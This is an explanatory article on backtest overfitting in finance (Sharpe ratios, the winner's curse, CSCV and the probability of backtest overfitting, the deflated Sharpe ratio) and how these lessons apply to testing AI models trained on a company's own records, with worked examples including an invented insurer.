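# Testing models trained on an organisation's own history: lessons from backtest overfitting in finance

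## What is a backtest, and what does it mean to train a model on an organisation's own history?

A backtest is a simulation of how a rule or model would have performed on past data. Investment firms run backtests before they risk money. An analyst applies a trading rule to old prices, day by day, and adds up what it would have earned. Other organisations now do something similar with AI models, which they train on their own records, such as insurance claims, support tickets, source code or legal files. They then give the model past cases and compare its answers with what happened or with what their staff decided at the time. A history-trained model is one trained or fine-tuned on one organisation's own past records.

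Quantitative finance, the part of the investment business that trades by statistical rules, has been running tests on past data for decades and has a large literature on how they mislead. Most of the vocabulary for these tests comes from that field, and a trading rule is the easiest example to learn it from.

### A trading rule on old prices

One popular trading rule, known as "crossing moving averages", compares a stock's average price over the last *m* days with its average over the last *n* days, where *m* is the smaller number. An analyst computes both averages each evening. If the short average is above the long one, the price has been rising lately and the analyst owns the stock the next day. Otherwise the money stays in cash. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) uses this rule as an example of the strategies that vendors sell to lay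 investors as mathematically sound.

To backtest the rule with *m* = 20 and *n* = 100, the analyst needs perhaps six years of daily closing prices. The analyst uses the first hundred days only to calculate the initial averages. Suppose that on the hundredth evening the 20-day average is $52 and the 100-day average is $50. The simulated account buys the stock, and the next day's price change counts as a gain or loss. Some weeks later the 20-day average falls to $49 while the 100-day average is still $50, so the account sells. The analyst subtracts the cost of each trade and continues to the end of the record, which gives about 1,400 daily returns from simulated trades.

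That list needs a score. Total profit is a poor one, because a rule can earn a lot by taking wild risks. The usual choice is the Sharpe ratio: the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe asset such as a government note would have paid), divided by the standard deviation of that return, which measures how much it jumps around. William Sharpe, the economist behind the ratio, describes it in the list of his *Articles and Papers* as a measure of return per unit of risk. Analysts normally state it per year, which means multiplying by the square root of the number of returns in a year:

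Sharpe ratio = (μ / σ) × √q

Here μ is the average excess return, σ its standard deviation and *q* the number of returns per year, about 252 for daily data. A rule that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 0.04% a day, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.04 and an annual ratio of about 0.6.

Any such figure is an estimate from a limited stretch of history. If returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years. With four years of data it is about 0.5, nearly as large as the 0.6 just computed. So much of a rule's score may be luck, even if the rule was fixed in advance and tested only once. Bailey and colleagues add that the standard deviation itself can be misleading when extreme returns are common or when one day's return depends on the previous day's.

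The analyst could have picked 20 and 100 arbitrarily, but more often the numbers come from the data, so it matters which data the analyst used. In-sample data are those used to build or choose the rule, and out-of-sample data are those not used for either purpose. Analysts usually get out-of-sample data from a holdout, a portion of past data set aside for testing. With six years of prices, the analyst might pick *m* and *n* on the first four years and then run the chosen rule once on the last two. Bailey and colleagues call a backtest realistic when the in-sample and out-of-sample results are consistent.

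A holdout depends on the analyst's discipline, because the later prices already exist. The analyst may have seen them, or may adjust the rule after a disappointing result. Bailey and colleagues single out two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who avoided this problem. They presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, on prices that did not exist yet.

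The last term is "trial", which means one model configuration that somebody scored, whether or not they kept it. An analyst who allows any two different whole numbers from 1 to 200 has 19,900 versions of the moving-average rule to choose from, and each one the analyst scores is a trial. Real strategies have more settings, such as how much to buy, when to take a profit and how large a loss should force a sale. The number of trials is the information that readers of a backtest most often lack, and it matters because the best of many attempts tends to look better than it is.

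### Models trained on company records

Bailey and colleagues use the Sharpe ratio in all their examples, but they note that their method works for any other measure of performance. For a history-trained model, the measure is usually a pass rate, an error rate or an agreement score (the share of cases in which the model gives the answer the organisation gave at the time). The form of the test depends on the kind of model.

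The oldest kind of model trained on an organisation's history is a predictor fitted to a table of past cases. In a bank's table, each row might be a loan. The final column records whether the loan was repaid, and the other columns hold details such as income, amount and length of employment. A statistical procedure finds the combination of these details that best predicts repayment. The bank can test the predictor simply by hiding the outcomes of some loans and comparing the predictions with them.

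Language models work from text instead of columns. A developer first pre-trains the model by training it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing. An organisation can then continue the pre-training on its own documents, so that the model learns the terms and facts in them. It can also fine-tune the model on a smaller set of example requests and good answers, which mostly changes how the model responds. Tests usually consist of questions with reference answers, some written by experts and some taken from the organisation's records.

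An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools to search and edit files, run programs and read the results. The natural way for a company to test one is to replay its own past work. It restores its code to its state before an engineer fixed some bug, gives the agent the original complaint, and checks the agent's repair by running tests or comparing it with a reference solution. A support team can do the same with old tickets.

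### What companies did in 2026

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, published the most detailed account of the second approach in August 2026. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes how the company continued pre-training Qwen-family open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For the larger model, the company selected 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from more than 19 trillion. About a third was the company's own documents, including case law, statutes, contracts, filings and decades of news. Another third was synthetic rewrites of those documents, and the rest was general material meant to stop the model losing its other abilities. Kardos-Nyheim (2026), in *How we built Thomson*, reports that the company has used less than ten per cent of its content so far.

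Before choosing any documents, Chen and colleagues screened the corpus for runs of 13 tokens that also occur in a test item, so that the model would not train on test material. They scored the model on public benchmarks and on 20 internal ones, for which subject-matter experts curated more than 11,000 items. Across seven public legal tests, the larger model averaged 69.6, against 63.2 for the Qwen model it started from.

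Some of the internal tests are close to backtests. In one, the model gets a passage from a judge's opinion and a passage the judge cited, and must decide whether the second supports or contradicts the first. The answer key is the signal word the judge wrote before the citation, "see" or "contra". Most of the others rely on answers or marking schemes that experts wrote for the test, and experts do not always agree. Kardos-Nyheim cites a legal benchmark on which three experts each marked the same answers out of ten, and their marks differed by almost two points on average.

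The company also had experts rate more than 3,000 conversations without knowing which system had produced each answer. They preferred Thomson to each of five OpenAI and Anthropic models. But Thomson had access to licensed legal and news databases, while its rivals had only the web. The comparison therefore measures whole systems, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and cannot isolate the effect of training on the archive. Thomson Reuters also opened the model to a group of legal and AI academics before the launch.

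The Thomson work is an example of trials outside finance. To decide how intensively to continue pre-training the model, the team tried 16 settings, combining four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the model) with four amounts of text. They then blended each resulting model with the original in various proportions and scored the blends on legal and general tasks. This was one of several searches. The final training run for the larger model cost under $450,000 in computing, out of roughly $40 million for the whole development.

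Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, by contrast uses its own history mainly for testing. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes a model that began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued its pre-training on a large mix of mostly code, then trained it with rewards on coding tasks that imitate real sessions in the editor. To choose a starting model, Cursor compared three candidates, partly by how well they predicted the text of the company's private code, which should not have been in their training data. DeepSeek V3.2 did best on this measure, but Cursor picked Kimi K2.5, which had more knowledge of programming libraries and ran efficiently on Cursor's equipment.

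The main test, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. In one task, an engineer complains that a job reported failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent gets the complaint, the relevant code and production logs full of unrelated warnings, and has to trace the fault to a bug in a build tool. A typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, though CursorBench's task descriptions are much shorter than theirs. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%, and the best model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 63.9%.

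CursorBench's tasks come from private sessions, which Cursor says avoids contamination of the training data. But Cursor also says that it uses the benchmark "throughout training and evaluation". A test that guides development decisions is no longer out-of-sample in the strict sense, even if the model never trains on its tasks. The scores also have little outside confirmation. The research group Epoch AI publishes them, but takes them from Cursor's own leaderboard. Unlike a plain replay, the first version of the benchmark paired requests from Cursor's staff with hand-curated best solutions, so the agent did not have to match what the engineer had originally done. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has since released a successor, Composer 2.5, on the same base model.

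Other companies have done the same. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes C3 AI, a business software firm whose programming framework does not appear in public training data. General models that could look up the documentation passed 11% of the firm's internal coding evaluation. With agents and tools they passed about 60%, but took around two minutes to respond. C3 AI fine-tunes its own models instead. Reddit used an Amazon service to build a moderation model on its community data, and reports that it misses fewer threats than the several models it replaced. Both results come from the companies' own evaluations. These models also tend to do only part of the work. Lorica reports that Thomson handles 5 to 10 per cent of the AI processing in CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant.

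### An invented insurer

Company reports seldom contain enough detail to follow one test from start to finish, so this example is invented. An insurer of homes and cars has files on 400,000 claims from 2018 to 2025. Each file contains the claim form, the policy, photographs, letters, the notes of the adjuster (the employee who handled the claim) and the decision. The insurer wants a model that reads a new claim and recommends paying, investigating or denying it.

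Its data team fine-tunes a language model on the claims from 2018 to 2023 and keeps those from 2024 and 2025 as a holdout. For each held-out claim, they remove the decision, give the model the rest of the file and compare its recommendation with what the adjuster did. The team tries 60 configurations, with different base models, instructions and selections of files, and scores each on the holdout. The best one agrees with the adjusters on 91% of claims. The team reports that figure to management, who take it to mean that the model will handle next year's claims correctly nine times out of ten.

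The 91% could be misleading for four reasons. The team chose the best of 60 trials by scoring them on the same claims used to calculate the 91%. The files may contain facts that the insurer learned only after the decision. Some claims and some outcomes are missing from the archive. Prices, policies, weather and fraud in 2027 may differ from those in the years the files cover.

Even if the team avoided all four, it would still be testing the model against an adjuster's decisions, which may have been wrong. The moving-average backtest doesn't have this problem because it uses actual price movements, which didn't depend on what the analyst believed.

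## Why does the best of many attempts look better than it is?

Every score on past data reflects both quality and luck. A trading rule may happen to buy just before a rally, or a claims model may happen to suit the claims in the test. An analyst who scores a single rule is as likely to have good luck as bad, but one who scores fifty and keeps the highest will usually keep a lucky one. That luck does not carry over to new data, so the score overestimates how good the rule is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

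Bailey and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for the simplest case, a set of trading rules with no skill. Every rule's true Sharpe ratio is then zero, so any score above zero for the best one is luck.

### The expected best of N scores

Suppose a researcher tests N such rules on one year of returns, and the score of one rule gives no clue to the score of another. With one year of data the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1, so each score behaves like a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the N draws averages about

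E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)]

E[max] is the expected highest score, in standard errors. Z gives the share of draws below a given value, and Z⁻¹ gives the value below which a given share of draws falls. For example, Z⁻¹[0.975] is 1.96, because 97.5% of draws fall below 1.96. e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577.

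The formula is a weighted average of two values. On average, one draw in N exceeds the lower value, Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N]. The highest of N draws falls below it only if all N draws do, which happens about 37% of the time when N is large. The upper value is a little higher, and the highest draw falls below it about 69% of the time. For large N, the highest draw follows a Gumbel distribution, whose average lies 57.7% of the way from the lower value to the upper one, so the formula gives the upper value a weight of γ ≈ 0.577.

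With N = 10, the two heights are 1.28 and 1.79, and their weighted average is 1.57. So a researcher who tries ten worthless rules on a year of prices should expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.57. Even a simple rule with seven on/off settings has 128 versions, and if all are worthless, the best will show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.6 on average.

The expected best score rises fastest over the first few trials. Going from 10 trials to 1,000 only doubles it, to about 3.3. A simpler expression, √(2 ln N), where N is the number of trials, always overestimates the true figure. It is useful for a quick check but inaccurate when N is small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that it gives 1.67 for four trials, while the correct value is 1.03.

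Bailey and colleagues simulated four years of daily prices as a random walk, in which every move is pure chance, and searched 8,800 versions of a rule that trades once a month. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard significance test gave a less than 1% probability that its true ratio was below zero, because the test treated it as the only version tried. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) describes 400 runs of a similar search. The winning ratios centred on 0.9 for the prices used in the search and on zero for a second random series. In one run the ratio fell from 1.59 on the first series to −0.18 on the second.

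### The insurer's best variant

The same arithmetic works for a claims model, with a different standard error. Suppose the insurer's team tests 50 variants on 400 claims, and each variant has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. For N = 50 the formula gives about 2.28 standard errors. If the variants' errors are independent, the best one will score about 4.5 points too high on average, getting about 338 claims right instead of 320.

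All 50 variants are equally good, so the team loses nothing by picking this one. The harm comes from believing its score, for instance if management has agreed to let a model pay claims without review once it passes 84%.

Variants usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the errors are independent, the real share is s² / (s² + e²), where s is the spread (standard deviation) of the variants' true accuracies and e is the standard error of each score. If both are 2 points, half of the winner's lead over the average variant is real. The share can be much lower on small tests. When Hu and Tang picked the best of several rewritten instructions for a language model on 16 test items, its real lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task.

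If the team has made only one choice, it can fix the problem by running the winner once on 400 claims that played no part in that choice. On average, the winner will score 80% on them. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) proves a general version of this: on new data, the score the team reports does not depend on the luck that picked the winner. This protection ends once the team uses the new claims to choose again, and Bailey and colleagues add that a holdout does not correct for how many rules an analyst tried.

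Two searches can agree on a score that is too high. A second team that tested 50 equally good variants on its own 400 claims would also report a best score near 84.5%, probably for a different variant. In one of Biau's examples, a search over 2,981 independent analyses of 100 observations gives an average estimate of 0.354 when the true value is zero. The estimate also varies only a third as much from study to study as one from an analysis fixed in advance, so the wrong answer looks unusually reproducible.

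### How much past data a search needs

More data shrinks the luck. With *y* years of returns, the standard error of a zero Sharpe ratio is 1/√y, so the expected best score is the figure from the formula divided by √y. Taking more frequent readings doesn't help, because the standard error depends on the number of years and not on whether the prices are daily or hourly. Solving for *y* gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length:

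minimum length in years ≈ ( [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)]] / E[max] )² < 2 ln N / E[max]²

Here E[max] is a Sharpe ratio that the analyst chooses, and the result is the length of data over which the best of N worthless rules would reach that ratio on average. If the analyst chooses a ratio of 1, two years of data allow only 7 independent trials and five years allow 45.

| Independent trials | Expected best score, in standard errors | Years at which the expected best Sharpe ratio is 1 | Upper bound, 2 ln N |
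|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| 128 | 2.62 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 | 13.8 |

When an analyst tests 45 worthless rules on five years of data, the best of them has a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average, and the chance that it reaches 1 is about 44%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that an analyst who goes beyond 45 trials is almost guaranteed a worthless rule with a ratio of 1.

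A test shorter than the minimum length cannot distinguish a Sharpe ratio of 1 from ordinary luck, but a longer one may still mislead. The calculation limits only the average size of the luck, and a given search may be luckier than average. With ten years of data, the best of 45 worthless rules still has an average ratio of 0.7, which an investor might find attractive. The search can also inflate the ratio of a rule with a little real skill, and investors who believe the inflated figure may borrow too much to back it. The calculation also depends on an accurate count of the trials, N. A more direct approach is to estimate the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), the chance that the best configuration in-sample ranks below the median out-of-sample.

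For the insurer, the number of test claims matters in the way the number of years does in a backtest. Halving the expected excess takes four times as many cases. To cut it from 4.5 points to 1 for 50 independent variants, the team would need about 8,300 claims.

### Trials that resemble each other

Real trials are rarely independent. Two versions of a moving-average rule that differ by one day will signal holding the stock on almost the same days, and two prompts for the same claims model will mostly get the same claims right. Luck therefore tends to inflate the best result less than it would across the same number of independent trials.

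In the simplest case, every pair of variants has the same correlation, ρ, between their errors. Each variant's error then splits into a part that all of them share, such as the effect of an unusually easy set of test claims, and a part of its own. Only the second part can put one variant ahead of another. It is √(1 − ρ) times the size of the whole error, so the expected excess is multiplied by the same factor. Suppose that for any two of the insurer's 50 variants, one is right and the other wrong on only 32 of the 400 claims. The correlation is then 0.75, and the expected excess falls from 4.5 points to a little over 2. In Hu and Tang's experiments, roughly half of the noise in the measured gains was common to all the rewrites of an instruction.

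Variants may also fall into groups of near-duplicates. If the insurer's 50 variants consist of five base models, each with ten wordings of the instructions that hardly change the answers, they count as about five trials. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) derives this rule for clusters of nearly identical trading strategies. To estimate the number of independent trials, Bailey and colleagues suggest principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns lie behind a set of related series. Their own search of 8,800 variants on a random walk is consistent with this. Its best ratio, 1.27 over four years, is what the formula gives for only about 100 independent trials, though one simulated price series is weak evidence for the exact count.

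The winner's excess can be large for AI models too. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of SWE-bench Verified, a public test of 500 programming tasks. The leaderboard listed 173 systems, and the top two had scored 79.2%. If all 173 were equally good and independent, the formula would put the winner's excess at nearly 5 points. Xu and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks and ranked the systems again, which preserves the correlations and real differences in quality between systems. They estimated the excess at 0.9 points, still more than the median step of 0.8 points by which the top score rose in 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, their estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

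Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, studied AI agents in which a language model repeatedly proposes, backtests and revises trading strategies. The trials overlapped so much that about 100 of them amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones. Gençay also used the expected-maximum formula to set a threshold that moves during the search. A strategy counts as a discovery only if it beats the score that luck alone would produce after that many trials. Of the 37 searches with this threshold, 36 ended without a discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. The agents' picks showed no clear profit on later data in either group.

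The threshold depends on the spread of the scores as well as their number, so padding a search with near-copies that have middling scores makes it easier to pass. The near-copies narrow the spread, which lowers the threshold more than the higher count raises it. To prevent this, Gençay sets a minimum value for the spread and never lets the threshold fall.

### When the winner does worse than the rest

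In the cases so far, the best attempt has dropped to the average of the other attempts once it stopped being lucky. Bailey and colleagues describe series in which it drops further, and they call the cause compensation effects.

The simulation used random series of profits, each adjusted to have the same average over the whole period. The better a series did in the first half, the worse it had to do in the second, so the best rule in-sample was bound to be the worst afterwards. For example, if the overall average is zero, a rule that earns 0.05% a day in the first half must lose 0.05% a day in the second.

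That result follows from the adjustment. A less artificial simulation made a rule's accumulated profit drift back towards a fixed level. After each step, 99.5% of the distance from that level remained, so half of any gap closed in about 138 steps. Rules that end the test period far above the level therefore tend to lose their gains, while those far below it tend to recover. The best past performer is the furthest above the level, so it tends to lose the most afterwards. In markets this could happen when too many investors crowd into the same trade or when a bubble bursts.

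Bailey and colleagues conclude that good backtests predict losses when advisers do not control for overfitting. Their simulation supports this only for strategies whose accumulated profits revert to a fixed level. If good months tended to follow good months, good backtests would predict profits.

Most tests of history-trained models have no such mechanism linking good results in the test to bad results later. Getting one claim right doesn't affect whether the model gets a later, unrelated claim right, so the insurer's lucky variant drops back to 80% and does no worse than the other 49. It would do worse only if there were a link, as there could be if the team chose the variant that did best in a year of hailstorms because it was good at roof claims. Many owners would have replaced their roofs since, so roof claims might be rarer than usual for a few years, and the variant's strength would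 count for less than in an ordinary year.

A team can also create the effect by splitting a fixed archive. Suppose every variant is 80% accurate on new claims and gets exactly 640 of 800 old claims right. A variant that gets 338 of the first 400 right (84.5%) gets only 302 of the other 400 right (75.5%). It looks worse than average in the second half, but it is as accurate as the others on new claims.

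### What counts as a trial

For a language model, trials include each prompt wording whose score the team compares, as well as each newly trained model. Hu and Tang had small models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time for up to 20 rounds, and kept a rewrite whenever it scored better. With 16 test items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

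Each mix of training data a team tries is also a trial, and so is each combination of training settings, such as the 16 that Thomson Reuters tried. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training, count too. A team that scores 20 checkpoints and releases the best has run 20 trials, though neighbouring checkpoints will be very similar. If the model looks up documents before answering, each setting for how many it fetches or how it splits them is another trial. Many teams have a second language model mark the answers. Each grader or marking scheme they try is also a trial, and if they keep the one that gives the best result, they are selecting on luck in the same way.

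Random seeds are an easily overlooked source of luck in a score. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods by which models train on their own output, found that results from one seed would have supported a false conclusion about which of two methods did less damage. Reporting the average of several seeds reduces the luck in a score, but reporting the best seed adds to it. Even identical models can score differently. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how researchers entered two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

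Teams usually lose count of their attempts because nobody needs the number at the time. An engineer tries a prompt, sees a poor score and deletes it. A colleague who left last year may have chosen the base model after comparing six on the same test claims. A supplier may have tried several versions of its own before delivery. Agents make the problem worse because one request can trigger dozens of tests that no person sees.

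People sometimes have a reason to leave out the failures. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, when the site let some companies publish only the score they preferred. Bailey, Ger and colleagues compare such selection to a financial adviser who sends out 10,240 letters, half predicting that a stock will rise and half that it will fall. Each month the adviser repeats this with only the people who received the correct prediction. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct predictions and don't know about the other letters.

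Automatically recording every scoring run, as Gençay's system did, would solve part of this, but it would not show how many of the recorded trials were really different. Harvey and Liu, who study the same problem for trading strategies in *Backtesting*, write that choosing the number of tests takes some judgement, and they recommend checking how much the corrected score changes when that number changes.

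## How can the overfitting of a selection process be measured?

An analyst can measure overfitting without a count of trials by repeating the selection on many different halves of the same record and checking how each winner ranks on the other half. If the winners often rank below the median there, the selection depends mostly on noise.

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) named this method combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV) in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, and use it to estimate that probability (PBO). They prefer it to a single holdout, which may by chance favour a bad rule or count against a good one. CSCV uses each period to choose a rule in some splits and to test it in others.

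### Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation

The method starts from a table, or matrix, in which each column is a configuration the analyst tried, each row is a period such as a day, and each cell holds the configuration's profit or loss in that period. All columns must cover the same periods. The analyst divides the rows, without shuffling them, into an even number, S, of equal blocks. The analyst then splits the blocks into two halves in every possible way, each time using one half to choose a configuration and the other to test it.

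In this invented example, four trading rules run for a year, divided into quarterly blocks (S = 4). The figures are profits in per cent.

| Block | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | −2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Four blocks give six splits. For the first split, the analyst adds up each rule's profit in blocks A and B. Rule 1 has the highest total, 11%. The analyst then ranks all four rules on blocks C and D, from 1 for the worst to 4 for the best. Rule 1 loses 5% there and ranks 1.

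The relative rank, ω, is this rank divided by the number of rules plus one, which here is 1/5 = 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the median. The last step converts ω into a logit, ln(ω / (1 − ω)), which is negative when the winner falls below the median and positive when it stays above.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Blocks used to test | Winner's test profit | Relative rank | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
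| A, B | Rule 1 | C, D | −5 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| A, C | Rule 2 | B, D | 4 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| A, D | Rule 1 | B, C | 2 | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| B, C | Rule 2 | A, D | 3 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| B, D | Rule 3 | A, C | 1 | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| C, D | Rule 3 | A, B | −3 | 0.2 | −1.39 |

The PBO is the share of splits with a negative logit, here four out of six, or 67%.

Rule 2 earned the most over the full year, so the analyst would probably choose it. It beats the median in all six halves but ranks first in only two, because half a year is short enough for a couple of good quarters to put Rule 1 or Rule 3 ahead. The 67% therefore applies to the procedure of picking the best rule from half a year of data, and an unreliable procedure can still pick a sound rule. Because each choice uses only half the record, Bailey and colleagues advise running CSCV on twice as much data as the analyst uses for the real choice.

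The number of splits grows quickly with the number of blocks, S. Twelve blocks give 924 splits, 16 give 12,870 (the 2014 draft misprints this as 12,780) and 24 give about 2.7 million. Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 in most cases. This divides four years of daily prices into quarters, which are long enough to keep weekly and monthly patterns intact. They also advise testing many more than ten configurations, because the relative rank can take only a few values when there are few configurations.

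The claim that 12,870 splits estimate the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) to within 0.01 assumes that the splits are independent. But they all come from the same 16 blocks, and two randomly chosen halves share four of their eight blocks on average. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) criticises the method for neglecting this overlap. The real margin of error is wider, and cutting the same data into more splits does little to narrow it.

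### What PBO shows on simulated data

Bailey and colleagues tested CSCV on simulated returns for 100 strategies over 1,000 days. They gave 99 strategies a Sharpe ratio of zero and varied the Sharpe ratio of the remaining one.

| Sharpe ratio of the last strategy | PBO | PBO with 200 strategies | PBO with 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
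| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.04 |

When the set contains one skilled strategy, the PBO falls, as it should, if that strategy has more skill or the record is longer. It rises if there are more worthless strategies that could be mistaken for the skilled one.

The first row is misleading. If no strategy has skill, the best strategy in one half of the data is as likely to rank above the median in the other half as below it, so the PBO should average about 0.5. The PBO in that row is near 1 because Bailey and colleagues adjusted each worthless series to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the whole record, which creates the compensation effects described earlier. The documentation of an R package for CSCV, *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, shows a PBO of exactly 1 on random data with the same adjustment.

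The adjustment also inflates the PBO in the second row. On ordinary returns, a worthless strategy that won by luck would fall below the median only half the time, so the PBO for 100 strategies and 1,000 days would be a little over 0.4.

Bailey and colleagues also checked CSCV against two other ways of calculating the PBO, one using 1,000 fresh simulations and the other using extreme value theory. CSCV's estimates differed from the extreme-value results by 2.1 percentage points on average and 9.9 at most, nearly always on the cautious side. But all three calculations used the adjusted series, so their agreement is weak evidence that CSCV is accurate on real returns.

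A second experiment is closer to how analysts work. It reuses the random walk and the 8,800 monthly trading rules described earlier, which differ in the day they enter, how long they hold, how large a loss makes them exit, and whether they bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule overall, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, bought on the eleventh business day and held for four days. CSCV estimates a PBO of 55% for this search. The best in-sample Sharpe ratio in each split was between 1 and 2.2, but in about 53% of the splits the rule that achieved it had a negative ratio out-of-sample.

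Bailey and colleagues then generated another random series and gave it a real seasonal effect, raising average returns in the first five days of each month by a quarter of a standard deviation. The search found a rule that bought on the first business day and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.54, not much higher than before, but the PBO was only 13%.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) distinguished two backtests with similar Sharpe ratios. The PBO of 55% is also about what luck alone should give. But this is one pair of series, and a single record of pure noise can easily give a PBO well away from 50%.

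### The deflated Sharpe ratio

CSCV needs the full results of every configuration. A second measure, the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR), needs only the winner's returns and two facts about the search. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, designed it to correct for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a bell curve:

DSR = Z[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + ((kurt − 1) / 4) × SR²) ]

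SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, not scaled to a year, and T is the number of periods. Z again gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. SR₀ is the threshold, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless trials would reach on average. It equals the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios multiplied by the expected maximum of N draws.

Skew measures whether large losses or large gains are more common, and kurt (kurtosis) measures how common extreme returns are. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. A Sharpe ratio is less reliable when a fund makes many small gains and an occasional large loss. In *The Sharp Razor* (2017), López de Prado gives the example of a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. With a threshold of zero, the formula gives 0.982 assuming the returns follow a bell curve, and 0.913 with the fund's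 actual skew of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.

The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives the example of a rule with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, a skew of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The rule is the best of 100 trials whose annual ratios have a variance of 0.5 (a standard deviation of 0.71). The best of 100 draws averages 2.53 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold is 0.71 × 2.53 = 1.79.

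The rule beats this threshold by 0.71 a year, or 0.0448 a day. Multiplying the daily figure by √1,249 gives 1.58, and dividing that by the skew and kurtosis correction of 1.24 gives 1.28. About 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28, so the DSR is 0.90, short of the usual pass mark of 0.95. If the analyst had recorded only 10 of the 100 trials, with the same variance, the threshold would drop to 1.11 and the DSR would rise to 0.99.

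The 0.90 means that if the rule's true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold, the measured ratio would come out below 2.5 about 90% of the time. The blog post misreads it as a 90% chance that the true ratio is positive. The chance that the rule has skill also depends on how common skill is among rules of its kind. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this misreading among five common mistakes.

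The DSR also depends heavily on which other trials the analyst counts. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) computed it for buying and holding a basket of US shares. The basket's Sharpe ratio was 1.15 in both cases, but its DSR was 0.99 alongside a few other strategies and 0.45 against 102 trials from a language model's search. Gençay regards 0.99 as the fairer figure because nobody had searched for buy-and-hold.

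According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), White's Reality Check (2000) resamples the results of every strategy tried, to test whether the best one really beats a benchmark. Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (2005) is a less conservative version.

### The insurer's matrix

CSCV works with any score that an analyst can calculate on part of the data, so the insurer from the earlier example can use it. Each column is one of the team's 60 configurations, each row is one of the 104 weeks in its holdout, and each cell holds that configuration's accuracy on that week's claims, measured against the adjusters' decisions. Eight blocks of 13 weeks, each covering a season, give 70 splits.

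Splitting the data by week works better than splitting it by claim because one storm can produce hundreds of similar claims. If the team shuffled claims at random, claims from the same storm would land in both halves, and a configuration that happened to suit that storm would score well in both, making the PBO too low. The team should also store the number of claims in each cell, so that a storm week counts for more than a quiet one when the team calculates each half's accuracy.

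CSCV repeats only the choice of a configuration, without retraining any models. If some configurations had been trained on claims from 2024, they would do well in both halves, and the PBO would be misleadingly low.

To fill the matrix, the team has to log these things for every run:

- the complete configuration, including the base model's version, training files, instructions, settings and random seed
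- the exact list of test claims, and the version of the marking scheme
- the model's answer to each claim, with its mark
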